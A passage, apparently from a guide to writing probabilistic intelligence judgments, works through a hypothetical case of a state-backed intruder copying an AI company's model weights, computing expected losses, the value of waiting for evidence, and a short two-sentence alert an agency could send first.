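In the new version, the chance that a state-backed intruder has the weights is 63% (70% × 90%), so "likely" was also correct for the combined claim in the original.

The 15% chance that the intruder still has access may matter more than the 70%. Even if an intruder with access had only a 50% chance of taking the next model, and losing it would cost $300 million, going offline would prevent an average loss of $22.5 million, more than the $20 million it would cost.

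It is also a reason not to wait until January. The new evidence has a one-in-three chance of lowering the estimate for the completed theft to 30%, and at that probability rebuilding would lose $5 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth about $1.7 million on average, far less than a second theft would cost.

The full version might take days to clear for release, which could be too long if the intruder is still inside. An agency in a hurry could send two sentences first:

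> We judge that an intruder likely (about 70%) copied the complete weights of the company's newest model in October. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on one report that we cannot confirm.

This is only slightly longer than the original. It leaves out the state, which the company doesn't need to know about before it replaces its passwords.
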